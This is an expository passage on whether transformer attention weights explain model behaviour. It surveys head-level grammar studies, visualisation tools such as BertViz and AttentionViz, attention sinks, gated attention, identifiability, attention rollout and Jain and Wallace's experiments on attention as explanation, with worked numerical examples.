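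To see what individual heads pick out, Vig and Belinkov searched 100,000 sentences for those in which a head produced its largest single weight. One head connects acronyms with the phrases they stand for. In "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)", GPT-2 splits the acronym into "AM" and "SA", and the head's largest weight runs from "AM" to "Safety", the word that supplies the next letter. This fits a model trained to predict what comes next, but it is easy to miss if one expects the head to connect each letter with its own word. Reading only the top sentences carries the same risk here as it did for BERT's hidden units, and they found that most heads picked out several kinds of pattern. *exBERT*, a tool also from 2019, gathers similar contexts from a corpus and combines their annotations to describe what a head has learned.

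### Heads as grammatical guessers

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used a stricter baseline. They ran the smaller BERT on *Wall Street Journal* articles with hand-checked grammatical labels. For each word, they took the other word that received the most weight from a head as that head's guess. They then compared the best of the 144 heads for each kind of grammatical link with the best fixed-position rule, such as "always guess the word two to the left".

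| Link | Example | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | *the* dog | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | threw the *ball* | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | *was* stolen | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and object | in the *garden* | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | the *dog* barked | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun | *film* review | 70.4% | 70.2% |
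| Verb and particle | gave *up* | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| All links together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head for particles has the highest accuracy, but the last column shows that always guessing the previous word is nearly as accurate. The head for nouns that modify other nouns is no better than always guessing the next word, even though it is the best of 144 heads. The head for direct objects is a real discovery, because it is more than twice as accurate as guessing the word at any fixed distance. No head is much good at grammar as a whole, and Clark and colleagues say that their striking examples are the relations on which heads do particularly well.

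They also tested for coreference, the kind of link that Vig thought he saw between "She" and "nurse". On a standard dataset, one BERT head connected a mention to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and following a simple set of hand-written rules 69%. For pronouns alone, the head scored 64% and the rules 70%. So some heads track coreference fairly well, but a line from a pronoun to a noun in a head like this would be wrong about a third of the time. The head Vig described is in a different model, and he gives no comparable figure for it.

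Grammatical information might also be spread over several heads. To measure this, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find the word that each word depends on, using the attention weights between words, in both directions, from all 144 heads. It was right for 61% of words, and for 77% when it could also use ready-made word vectors to decide which heads to rely on. A classifier given only the word vectors and the distances between words scored 58%. When the word vectors were combined with attention weights from a BERT whose parameters were random apart from its own word and position vectors, the score was 30%. Words and their positions alone therefore cannot account for the 77%, so BERT's attention weights must contain a good deal of grammatical information.

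These claims are about information the model has learned, which Clark and colleagues say they set out to study. They say that finding a head that captures a grammatical relation would be important even if the model did not always use it when making predictions. Their percentages are good evidence for such claims, but Vig could not have used such percentages to tell whether the head he examined influenced what GPT-2 wrote after "She".

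### Queries and keys from many sentences

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lets users browse many inputs without annotations, whereas counting requires someone to decide in advance what to count. For each head, it plots the query and key of every token in 200 sentences, about 10,000 points in all, on one map, using t-SNE or a similar method to project the vectors onto the map. Users can view the maps for all 144 heads of BERT or GPT-2 together and open any of them to see the individual points.

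The idea is that a query should be close to the keys that receive a lot of its weight. Raw queries and keys do not behave like this, because attention depends on the dot product, and a long key can have a large dot product with a query that is far away. Yeh and colleagues get around this with two adjustments that leave every attention weight unchanged. First, they add the same vector $v$ to all of a head's keys, choosing it so that the queries and keys have the same centre. Each score changes from $q \cdot k_j$ to

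$$q \cdot (k_j + v) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot v$$

and the extra term is the same for every key, so the softmax removes it, just as it removed the second neuron's 4 in the table above. They also multiply every query by a number $c$ and divide every key by it, which cancels in the dot product. They choose $c$ to make closeness match the dot product as well as possible. On one dataset, the average correlation between distance and dot product was then −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect match.

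Several kinds of head have recognisable maps. In BERT's third layer, some maps are spirals, with words from the start of a sentence on the outside and later words further in. Line drawings of single sentences showed that in one of these heads, each token attends to the next one. Heads in which tokens attend to themselves, or to other occurrences of the same word, produce clusters of related words. The maps looked much the same for most datasets, but one shape appeared only when the input was pairs of sentences for comparison. A map made from one collection of text can therefore miss part of a head's behaviour.

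A user could easily misread these maps. Two neighbouring points may come from different sentences, in which case the model never compared them. The maps are also subject to the distortions of t-SNE. One researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The spiral was safe to interpret because Yeh and colleagues checked it against the attention weights in actual sentences.

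Their most puzzling discovery was that in many GPT-2 heads the queries are much shorter than the keys, or the other way round. None of the experts could explain it. The imbalance does not affect the trained model's attention, because multiplying the queries by $c$ and dividing the keys by $c$ would remove it without changing any attention weight. It may still interest people who train models, since Yeh and colleagues cite later work that links uncontrolled query and key lengths to unstable training.

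AttentionViz leaves out the value vectors too. Yeh and colleagues write that it is unclear how to draw them alongside queries and keys.

### BertViz in 2026

Other tools lay out the same weights differently. *Dodrio* (2021), for example, is a web-based tool that shows attention at several levels of abstraction. BertViz still has a large following. Gitpedia's *BertViz* page, copied automatically from the code-sharing site GitHub, recorded 8,073 stars (users' bookmarks) and an update in May 2026.

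According to the *BertViz* page on PyPI, the head and model views now work with most models in the Hugging Face library. For translation models, users can switch between attention within the source text, attention within the translation, and attention from one to the other. They can also save a picture as a web page. The neuron view works only with BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, because it needs queries and keys that the library does not normally return. There are still only three views, and none shows value vectors or lets the user change a weight and rerun the model.

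Long texts remain a problem because each head has a weight for every pair of tokens. Running BERT-Large on a 500-token text produces 96 million weights to draw. The page recommends displaying only some of the layers, which keeps the tool responsive, but users must then already have an idea of where to look.

The page's section "Attention as 'explanation'?" warns that attention weights do not necessarily explain a prediction directly, and points to saliency tools for finding out how the input affects the output. Huang and Chan's tests on film reviews showed that these tools have weaknesses too.

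## Why a large attention weight may carry little information

BertViz does not show the value vectors, which differ in length, and a large weight on a short vector adds almost nothing to the output. In a long text, very different sets of weights can also produce the same weighted average of these vectors. In the deeper layers, the vector at a word's position holds information from many other words, so a line drawn to "nurse" does not show attention to that word alone.

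### Long and short vectors

After a head has averaged the value vectors, the layer multiplies the result by an output matrix. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out, the arithmetic gives the same answer if the multiplication comes first. If $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at position $j$ after this multiplication, the head's output is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

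Position $j$ therefore contributes the product $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and the weight is only one of its two factors. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the contribution by the product's norm, or length, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. In this made-up example, a BERT head reads a short review that ends with a separator, the token that marks the end of each text in BERT's input.

| Token | Weight | $f(x)$ | Length of $f(x)$ | Weight × $f(x)$ | Length of product |
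|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.15 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | (0.45, 0.60) | 0.75 |
| film | 0.05 | (0, 2) | 2.0 | (0, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| separator | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |

An ordinary heatmap would be dark at the separator and pale everywhere else, whereas a heatmap of the last column would be dark at "dreadful", which supplies most of the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared the two kinds of picture in the smaller BERT, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia that Clark and colleagues had also used. Each extract has two consecutive paragraphs, with a separator after each, and an average of 122 tokens. Separators, punctuation and the token that opens the input receive remarkably large weights, as Clark and colleagues had reported. But by the length of the product, these tokens contribute little. Their vectors tend to be shortest where their weights are largest:

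| Token | Rank correlation between weight and length of $f(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Opening token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

For other tokens, weight and length are almost unrelated. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of the mean, so for most words the weight should still be a fair guide to the contribution. There are exceptions, such as one head in the second layer where the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

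Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between rarity and vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words like "the" mainly through their shorter vectors, which an attention heatmap doesn't show.

In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues extracted more accurate word alignments from the products than from the attention weights. They also found that earlier and later layers align different words. When the model had just read "a" and was about to write "student", earlier layers concentrated on "ein" ("a") and later ones on "Schüler" ("student"). A grid that labels each row with the word about to be written would make the earlier layers' alignments look wrong.

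A norm-based picture still ignores direction. If $f(x)$ for "film" were (−9, −12), its product would be (−0.45, −0.60), which exactly cancels the product for "dreadful". The picture would show both words equally dark even though the head added almost nothing. The picture also describes the output of only one head, which later layers may not use.

### Attention sinks

Many heads in GPT-2 also put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, which Vig called "null attention". Clark and colleagues suggested that a BERT head puts its weight on the separator when the text does not contain what the head responds to. They called this a no-op, short for "no operation", and found that changing how much weight heads put on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. The short separator vectors explain how a no-op can work, since a head can put nearly all its weight on a short vector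 and leave the position it is updating almost unchanged.

Researchers now call such a position an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted sinks in three Llama 3.1 models, using 170 prompts. They classed a head as a strong sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.8.

| Model | Attention heads | Strong sinks |
|---|---|---|
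| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% |

In the largest model, then, almost four out of five attention patterns would show little except a dark first column.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect deep models from over-mixing. Every attention layer averages vectors from different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to be useful. A head that puts its weight on a short vector at the first position mixes in very little. Larger models and longer texts involve more mixing, so the theory predicts stronger sinks in both. The Llama figures fit the prediction about size. To test the prediction about length, Barbero and colleagues trained small models on the same total amount of text, divided into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on pieces of 128 tokens formed essentially no sinks,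 while sinks were common in those trained on longer pieces. The models reached similar losses.

They also changed single words in prompts to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". This altered the vectors at other positions much more when they removed the special token that opens the text. This comparison is harder to interpret, because removing a token that was always present in training can disrupt the model in other ways. In one of their own small models, removing the token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

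Over-mixing and the no-op account are compatible, since over-mixing explains why a deep model benefits from inactive heads and the no-op account describes how a head becomes inactive. For example, a head in Gemma 7B's first layer responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and is otherwise inactive, putting its weight on the opening token. The value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the opening token.

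### Why the weight has to go somewhere

The attention weights must sum to one, so a head cannot give every position a weight of zero. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for at least one simple task this constraint forces a sink to form. The task is to output the average of the preceding vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position.

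If the head put a substantial share of its weight on ordinary tokens at an ordinary position, it could output zero there only if those tokens' value vectors were close to zero. But the same value vectors must carry the tokens' content when the trigger appears. The opening token has no content to carry, so its value vector can be zero. As the error on the task shrinks, the weight on the opening token must therefore approach 1 at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer.

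Ran-Milo also constructs a solution that replaces the softmax with a ReLU and has no sink. ReLU weights need not sum to one, so the head can give every position a weight of zero. The proof strongly suggests that the softmax causes the sinks in heads that switch on and off, like the apostrophe head, but it does not show that every sink in a trained model is a no-op.

A GPT-style model may single out the first position because the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never mixes its value vector with any others. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* by forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself as well. The share of heads whose average weight on that token exceeded 0.3 rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2 7B and from 0 to 51% in Qwen2-7B. It rose only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B, so the explanation does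 not fit every model equally well.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2 7B the vector passing between layers at the first position suddenly becomes very long around layer 2, where the sink also appears. The paper suggests that the long vector triggers the sink, which is plausible, but their appearing around the same layer does not establish it. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) intervened on the small GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the word vectors. When they gave the first token the position vector of the second, the average weight on the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.017. When they erased the first token's word vector but kept its position vector, the weight was 0.561.

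In GPT-2, a dark square at the first word has almost nothing to do with the word. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the sink to three interacting parts of the model, but for each part, there are other designs that lack it and still have sinks. They conclude that no single mechanism explains sinks in all transformers. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, sinks move or vanish from one step to the next. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), masking the strongest sinks does little harm to those models.

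### Sinks that do add something

Not every sink is a no-op. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink that look identical in an attention map. They studied vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. In some heads the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length, as the no-op account predicts. In others it had an ordinary length, so the head added nearly the same substantial vector at every position, which they call a broadcast.

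They confirmed the difference by intervention. Setting the sink's value vector to zero barely changed the final representations in the no-op heads but changed them substantially in the broadcast heads. Replacing a broadcast sink's vector with the head's average sink vector had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's vector. These heads therefore broadcast mostly the same thing for every image, so even here a large weight is poor evidence that the head took information from that particular patch.

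These experiments used image models, so they don't show how common broadcasts are in language models. They do show that we can't assume every dark column is empty. A researcher has to inspect the value vectors to tell empty columns from broadcasts.

Leaving the sink out of the picture can also make small weights look large. Suppose a head puts 0.96 of its weight on the first token, 0.03 on "nurse" and 0.01 on "doctor". If someone deletes the first column and rescales the rest to sum to one, the picture shows 0.75 for "nurse" and 0.25 for "doctor". This looks like a strong preference for "nurse", but both words contribute very little to the head's output unless their value vectors are unusually long.

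### Gated attention

If sinks form because a head has no other way to switch itself off, giving it one should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did this by adding a gate after each head. If $Y$ is the output of the head and $X$ the vectors entering the layer, the gated output is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

where $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A gate value near zero suppresses the output wherever the weights happen to be.

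In their experiments, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention across layers from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also made the models slightly better, for example raising a 15-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) counts the success of such designs as strong causal support for the no-op theory. Kiya and colleagues name Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss among recent architectures that reflect the effort to reduce sinks.

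In the image models of Fesser and colleagues, gating reduced the number of sinks they classified as no-ops from 0.25 per image to zero, but increased the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. The first result supports the no-op theory, and the second suggests that removing one use of sinks can encourage another.

Gated models should produce more varied heatmaps, but their weights are not necessarily easier to interpret. A position's contribution depends on the gate as well as the weight and the value vector. A head could put 0.9 of its weight on "river" and still contribute almost nothing, because a gate value of 0.01 removes nearly all of the head's output. An ordinary attention heatmap would show the weight but not the gate value.

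### Different weights with the same output

The head's output might not determine its weights, even if all the value vectors had the same length. For a simple example in which the lengths differ, suppose three words have the single-entry value vectors 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both give an average of 2, so the rest of the model would receive the same number from the head in either case. Yet the middle word has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second.

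Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this can happen whenever a text is long enough compared with the value vectors. Take a text of 128 tokens and a head whose value vectors have 64 entries, as in BERT. For one position there are 128 weights to choose. Keeping the 64 entries of the output the same imposes 64 linear equations, and making the weights sum to one adds another. That leaves at least

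$$128 - 64 - 1 = 63$$

independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The weights must also stay non-negative, but the softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed.

The number of free directions grows with the length of the text. In the models of Qiu and colleagues, heads have 128 entries, so a text of the maximum length, 4,096 tokens, leaves at least 3,967 free directions at the last position. In short texts there are usually none. Vig's sentences about the doctor and the nurse have far fewer tokens than the 64 entries in each GPT-2 head, so this argument is no reason to doubt his picture.

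### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues propose drawing "effective attention", which projects the weights onto the directions that affect the output and so removes the component that cannot. In the three-word example, both sets of weights become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). This resolves the ambiguity, but the new weights do not sum to one, and in other examples some are negative. The third word has the highest effective attention because its value is largest, although its original weight was only 0.2.

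Applying this correction to BERT removed the peak of attention on separators in the middle layers, which agrees with the norm-based pictures. The two corrections are related because moving weight onto or off a very short vector hardly changes the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) suggests another correction, which keeps the weights non-negative and summing to one.

### Which weights the queries and keys allow

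Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof considers only the averaging step. A head's weights are computed from its queries and keys, which limits the values they can take. For 128 tokens, the table of scores has 128 rows, but queries and keys with 64 entries can produce at most 64 independent rows. Many tables of weights that would give the right output therefore cannot arise.

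Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 random alternative tables of attention weights that satisfied the conditions in Brunner and colleagues' proof. Every one would have required more independent rows than the head could produce. This shows that the head cannot produce a typical alternative, though random sampling could easily miss rare ones that it can. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than people had thought, but not always unique.

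Counting the free directions for a single position also supports the objection. If the keys and values stay fixed, the weights at that position depend only on the 64 entries of its query. To leave the output unchanged, a different query would have to reproduce all 64 of the output's entries. With 64 conditions and 64 adjustable numbers, the query generally cannot change gradually without changing the output. So although many other weights would give the same output, the trained head usually cannot reach them through small changes in its query. The original result still matters to anyone who edits attention weights directly, because the edited weights need not be ones that the queries and keys could produce.

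### What a deep vector still says about its word

Attention pictures label each position with its input word, but after the first layer the vector at that position also reflects other words in the text. In older models with a recurrent encoder, the encoder mixes words before attention is applied, which complicates erasure tests.

Brunner and colleagues used derivatives to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden vector in BERT. The median contribution from a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, a different token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

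Yet Brunner and colleagues could still recover the right token from its hidden vector 93% of the time, even in the last layer. They trained a linear map to turn each hidden vector back into its input vector, then looked for the closest token in the same sentence. This is compatible with the 10.7% figure, because their texts averaged 58 tokens and an equal share would have been only 1.7%, about a sixth as much. These shares also measure sensitivity to small changes, with the same weaknesses as saliency elsewhere, so they are not literal proportions of information. A line to a position in a deep layer probably does have something to do with its word, but it may also reflect information mixed in from its neighbours.

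### Tracing attention back through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, suggested a way to trace the weights back to the input. They call it attention rollout. In each layer it averages the attention patterns of all the heads into a single table $W$. A transformer adds the heads' output to the vector already at each position, so rollout gives half the credit to that existing vector:

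$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the tables for successive layers takes the product of the shares along every path from an input word to the final position and adds these products together.

For example, a two-layer model might process the phrase "not bad film". In the first layer, "bad" puts 0.8 of its attention weight on "not" and 0.2 on itself, while "film" puts 0.4 on "bad" and 0.6 on itself. In the second layer, "film" puts 0.8 on "bad" and 0.2 on itself.

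| Row used for the final vector at "film" | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in layer 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Layer 2 after adding the existing vector | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Layer 1 row for "bad", after the same step | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Layer 1 row for "film", after the same step | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rollout over both layers | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The last row is 0.4 times the row for "bad" plus 0.6 times the row for "film". The second-layer heatmap shows no connection from "film" to "not", but rollout shows one through "bad".

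Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each input token in turn with an unknown-word marker and compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the rankings from attention. They also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow that can reach each input word.

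| Method | Rank correlation, first layer | Rank correlation, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Rollout does clearly better than the last layer's weights. But the first layer's weights, with no tracing, do almost as well as rollout over all six layers. On a larger model, a compressed version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, the correlation with saliency was only slightly higher for rollout (0.13) than for the last layer's weights (0.09).

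### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only the weights, so it has the same problem with short vectors. It also assumes an equal split between old and new information, but in a real model the balance depends on the lengths of both vectors. Rollout ignores the feedforward networks too. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to regression models, therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden vectors change.

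Sinks make the problem much worse. Suppose every position in every layer puts 46.7% of its weight on the first token, the average that Qiu and colleagues measured in their ungated model. Each layer of rollout then transfers about 23% of the remaining credit to that token. After ten layers, the first token has 93% of the credit, even if its value vectors are close to zero. Abnar and Zuidema warn of a bias towards early tokens in GPT-style models and recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to, but that correction would not remove a sink.

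Rollout cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, because the shares it assigns to inputs are all non-negative. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout's estimates do not depend on which class the model scores highest. If a classifier gives similar scores to "positive" and "negative", rollout produces the same map for both.

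### A failed search for word relations

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) encountered the mixing problem in *LLMs Explain't* when they tried to use attention to study abstraction. They wanted to know whether particular heads connect a specific word such as "Labradoodle" with a general one such as "dog". They followed the usual procedure of drawing heatmaps and BertViz diagrams, selecting the strongest connections and comparing them with the expected relations. Then they checked whether the vectors in deeper layers still corresponded to the words on the labels. By the middle layers, a token's hidden vector had become much less similar to its original word vector, so they abandoned the interpretation.

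The drop in similarity is weaker evidence than they suggest. Brunner and colleagues also found that BERT's deeper vectors move away from the input vectors, but that a linear map could still recover nearly all the words. A direct comparison of the two vectors misses information that the model has kept in a different form.

Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and the resulting maps still seemed to have linguistic structure. This is more worrying than their other check for anyone who relies on how a map looks. They give no figures, but the result fits Vig and Belinkov's finding that the GPT-2 head most closely aligned with grammar just attends to the previous word.

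## Tests of whether attention weights track what drives a prediction

A head can put a large weight on a vector that adds almost nothing to its output, and different weights can produce the same average, so a heatmap can mislead someone about what drove a prediction. In 2019 two pairs of researchers independently tried to find out how often this happens in practice by experimenting on trained classifiers.

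Jain and Wallace (2019) began *Attention is not Explanation* with a sentence they thought summed up the common view, that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". The sentence comes from the erasure paper by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, though the citation, "Li et al. (2016)", is easily mistaken for the visualisation paper by Li and colleagues. The full sentence limits the claim to tasks such as translation and summarisation, where parts of the output line up with parts of the input. Jain and Wallace dropped that limit and tested other kinds of task, so their results challenge the broader view without contradicting the original sentence. The broader view was common enough that Wallace had earlier presented a form of attention as making a model interpretable.

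Some researchers reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

### A classifier with one attention pattern

The models in these experiments are much simpler than BERT or GPT-2. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text and produces a hidden vector $h_t$ at each position. A single attention computation gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the weighted average into a prediction. With two labels, the predicted probability is

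$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr)$$

where $\theta$ is a vector of learned parameters and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each text has only one heatmap, and only the final layer comes after it. If attention weights can explain a prediction anywhere, they should be able to do it here.

For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained a version with an averaging encoder, in which $h_t$ depends only on the word at position $t$.

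They used twelve datasets. Seven were for two-label classification, including film reviews (positive or negative), newsgroup posts (baseball or hockey) and hospital discharge summaries (diabetes or not). Four were for answering questions about a passage. The last was for natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average text length ranged from 8 words in the simplest question-answering set to almost 2,200 in a set of discharge summaries.

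### Agreement with gradients and deletions

In the first experiment, Jain and Wallace gave each word two other importance scores. The gradient score is the word's saliency with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when they erase the word. They measured this change by the total variation distance, which adds up the changes in the probabilities of all the labels and halves the result:

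$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}, \hat{y}') = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}'_i|$$

If "positive" drops from 0.9 to 0.7 and "negative" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the distance is 0.2.

They then used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of words by attention weight with the ranking by each score. τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives the average correlation for some of the datasets, or a range where the averages differed between labels.

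| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
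| Inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The high figures for the averaging encoder follow partly from the algebra. With the weights fixed, the derivative with respect to word $x_t$ is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at that point. In the averaging encoder only $h_t$ depends on word $t$, so the sum has a single term, which contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor. In the LSTM every hidden vector depends on word $t$, so its derivative involves all the weights. The gap between the two gradient columns is therefore roughly what one would expect from the LSTM's mixing of words, which Jain and Wallace also suspect is the cause.

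They concede that gradients and deletions are not a ground truth for judging attention. More recent tests support this caution and suggest that when attention and gradients disagree, the gradients may be wrong. In Huang and Chan's deletion tests on film reviews, last-layer attention did better than saliency. Basu and Chakraborty found that the better method depends on the model and the language. With the LFM2 model on French text, gradient scores had a win rate of 73.4% against random sets of words, compared with 59.6% for attention scores. With a Qwen model on German text, attention scores were slightly ahead, at 82.7% to 80.4%.

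Kendall's τ is also a poor match for how people read heatmaps, because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose two methods rank the same three words highest in a 100-word review, in the same order, but order the other 97 at random. Only 294 of the 4,950 pairs include at least one of the top three words, so τ would be about 0.06, although the two heatmaps would highlight the same words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to the correlations. They reply that gradient and leave-one-out scores correlate with each other better than attention does with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, and noise should have lowered that correlation too. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because gradients and deletions both measure the effect of changing an input word and so may rank even unimportant words similarly. The experiment shows that attention ranks words differently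 overall, but not how often the rankings differ on the few words that a heatmap makes darkest.

### Shuffled and substituted weights

In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden vectors as they were and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the positions. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had originally received a large weight. One example is a negative film review whose attention map has a dark square at "waste". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the weights changed this by a median of only 0.006.

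Their third experiment was a deliberate search for counterfactual attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the prediction almost unchanged. To measure the difference between two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each set with their average, $m_t = (\alpha_t + \alpha'_t)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha'_t \ln\frac{\alpha'_t}{m_t}$$

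The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when no word has weight in both sets. For the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) it is 0.62. The search adjusted the weights step by step to increase the divergence, with a heavy penalty if the output moved by more than a tolerance ε, which was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

For many texts, the search came close to the maximum. In the review with "waste", it found weights that highlight other words, including "was", and still give a probability of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so neither heatmap should be convincing. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one word had a large original weight.

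However, the film review was an easy case for the search, because a tolerance of 0.01 is much looser for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6 before the squashing function, and any score below −3.9 stays within the tolerance because it gives a probability under 0.02. Near a probability of 0.5, the score could move by only 0.04.

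Jain and Wallace admit that the attention computation might be unlikely to produce the substituted weights, and that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter soon disputed that the existence of a second heatmap means the first fails to explain the prediction.

### Why the diabetes summaries were different

Discharge summaries that the model classified as diabetic were the clearest exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions greatly. The search found only weights similar to the originals for these summaries, but it found very different weights for those classified as not diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong evidence of diabetes, and that the predicted probability of diabetes falls when the model gives them too little weight.

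The formula for the prediction helps explain this. Multiplying each hidden vector by $\theta$ before averaging gives the same result, so each position has a single score, $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores. The table shows the resulting probabilities for two made-up texts with three positions each.

| Attention weights | Scores 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | Scores 6, −2, −2 |
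|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

In the first text, the positions have almost the same score, so the weights hardly affect the prediction. In the second, the prediction depends on how much weight the first position gets. A summary that mentions diabetes is like the second text. If a summary contains no evidence of diabetes, changing the weights cannot add any.

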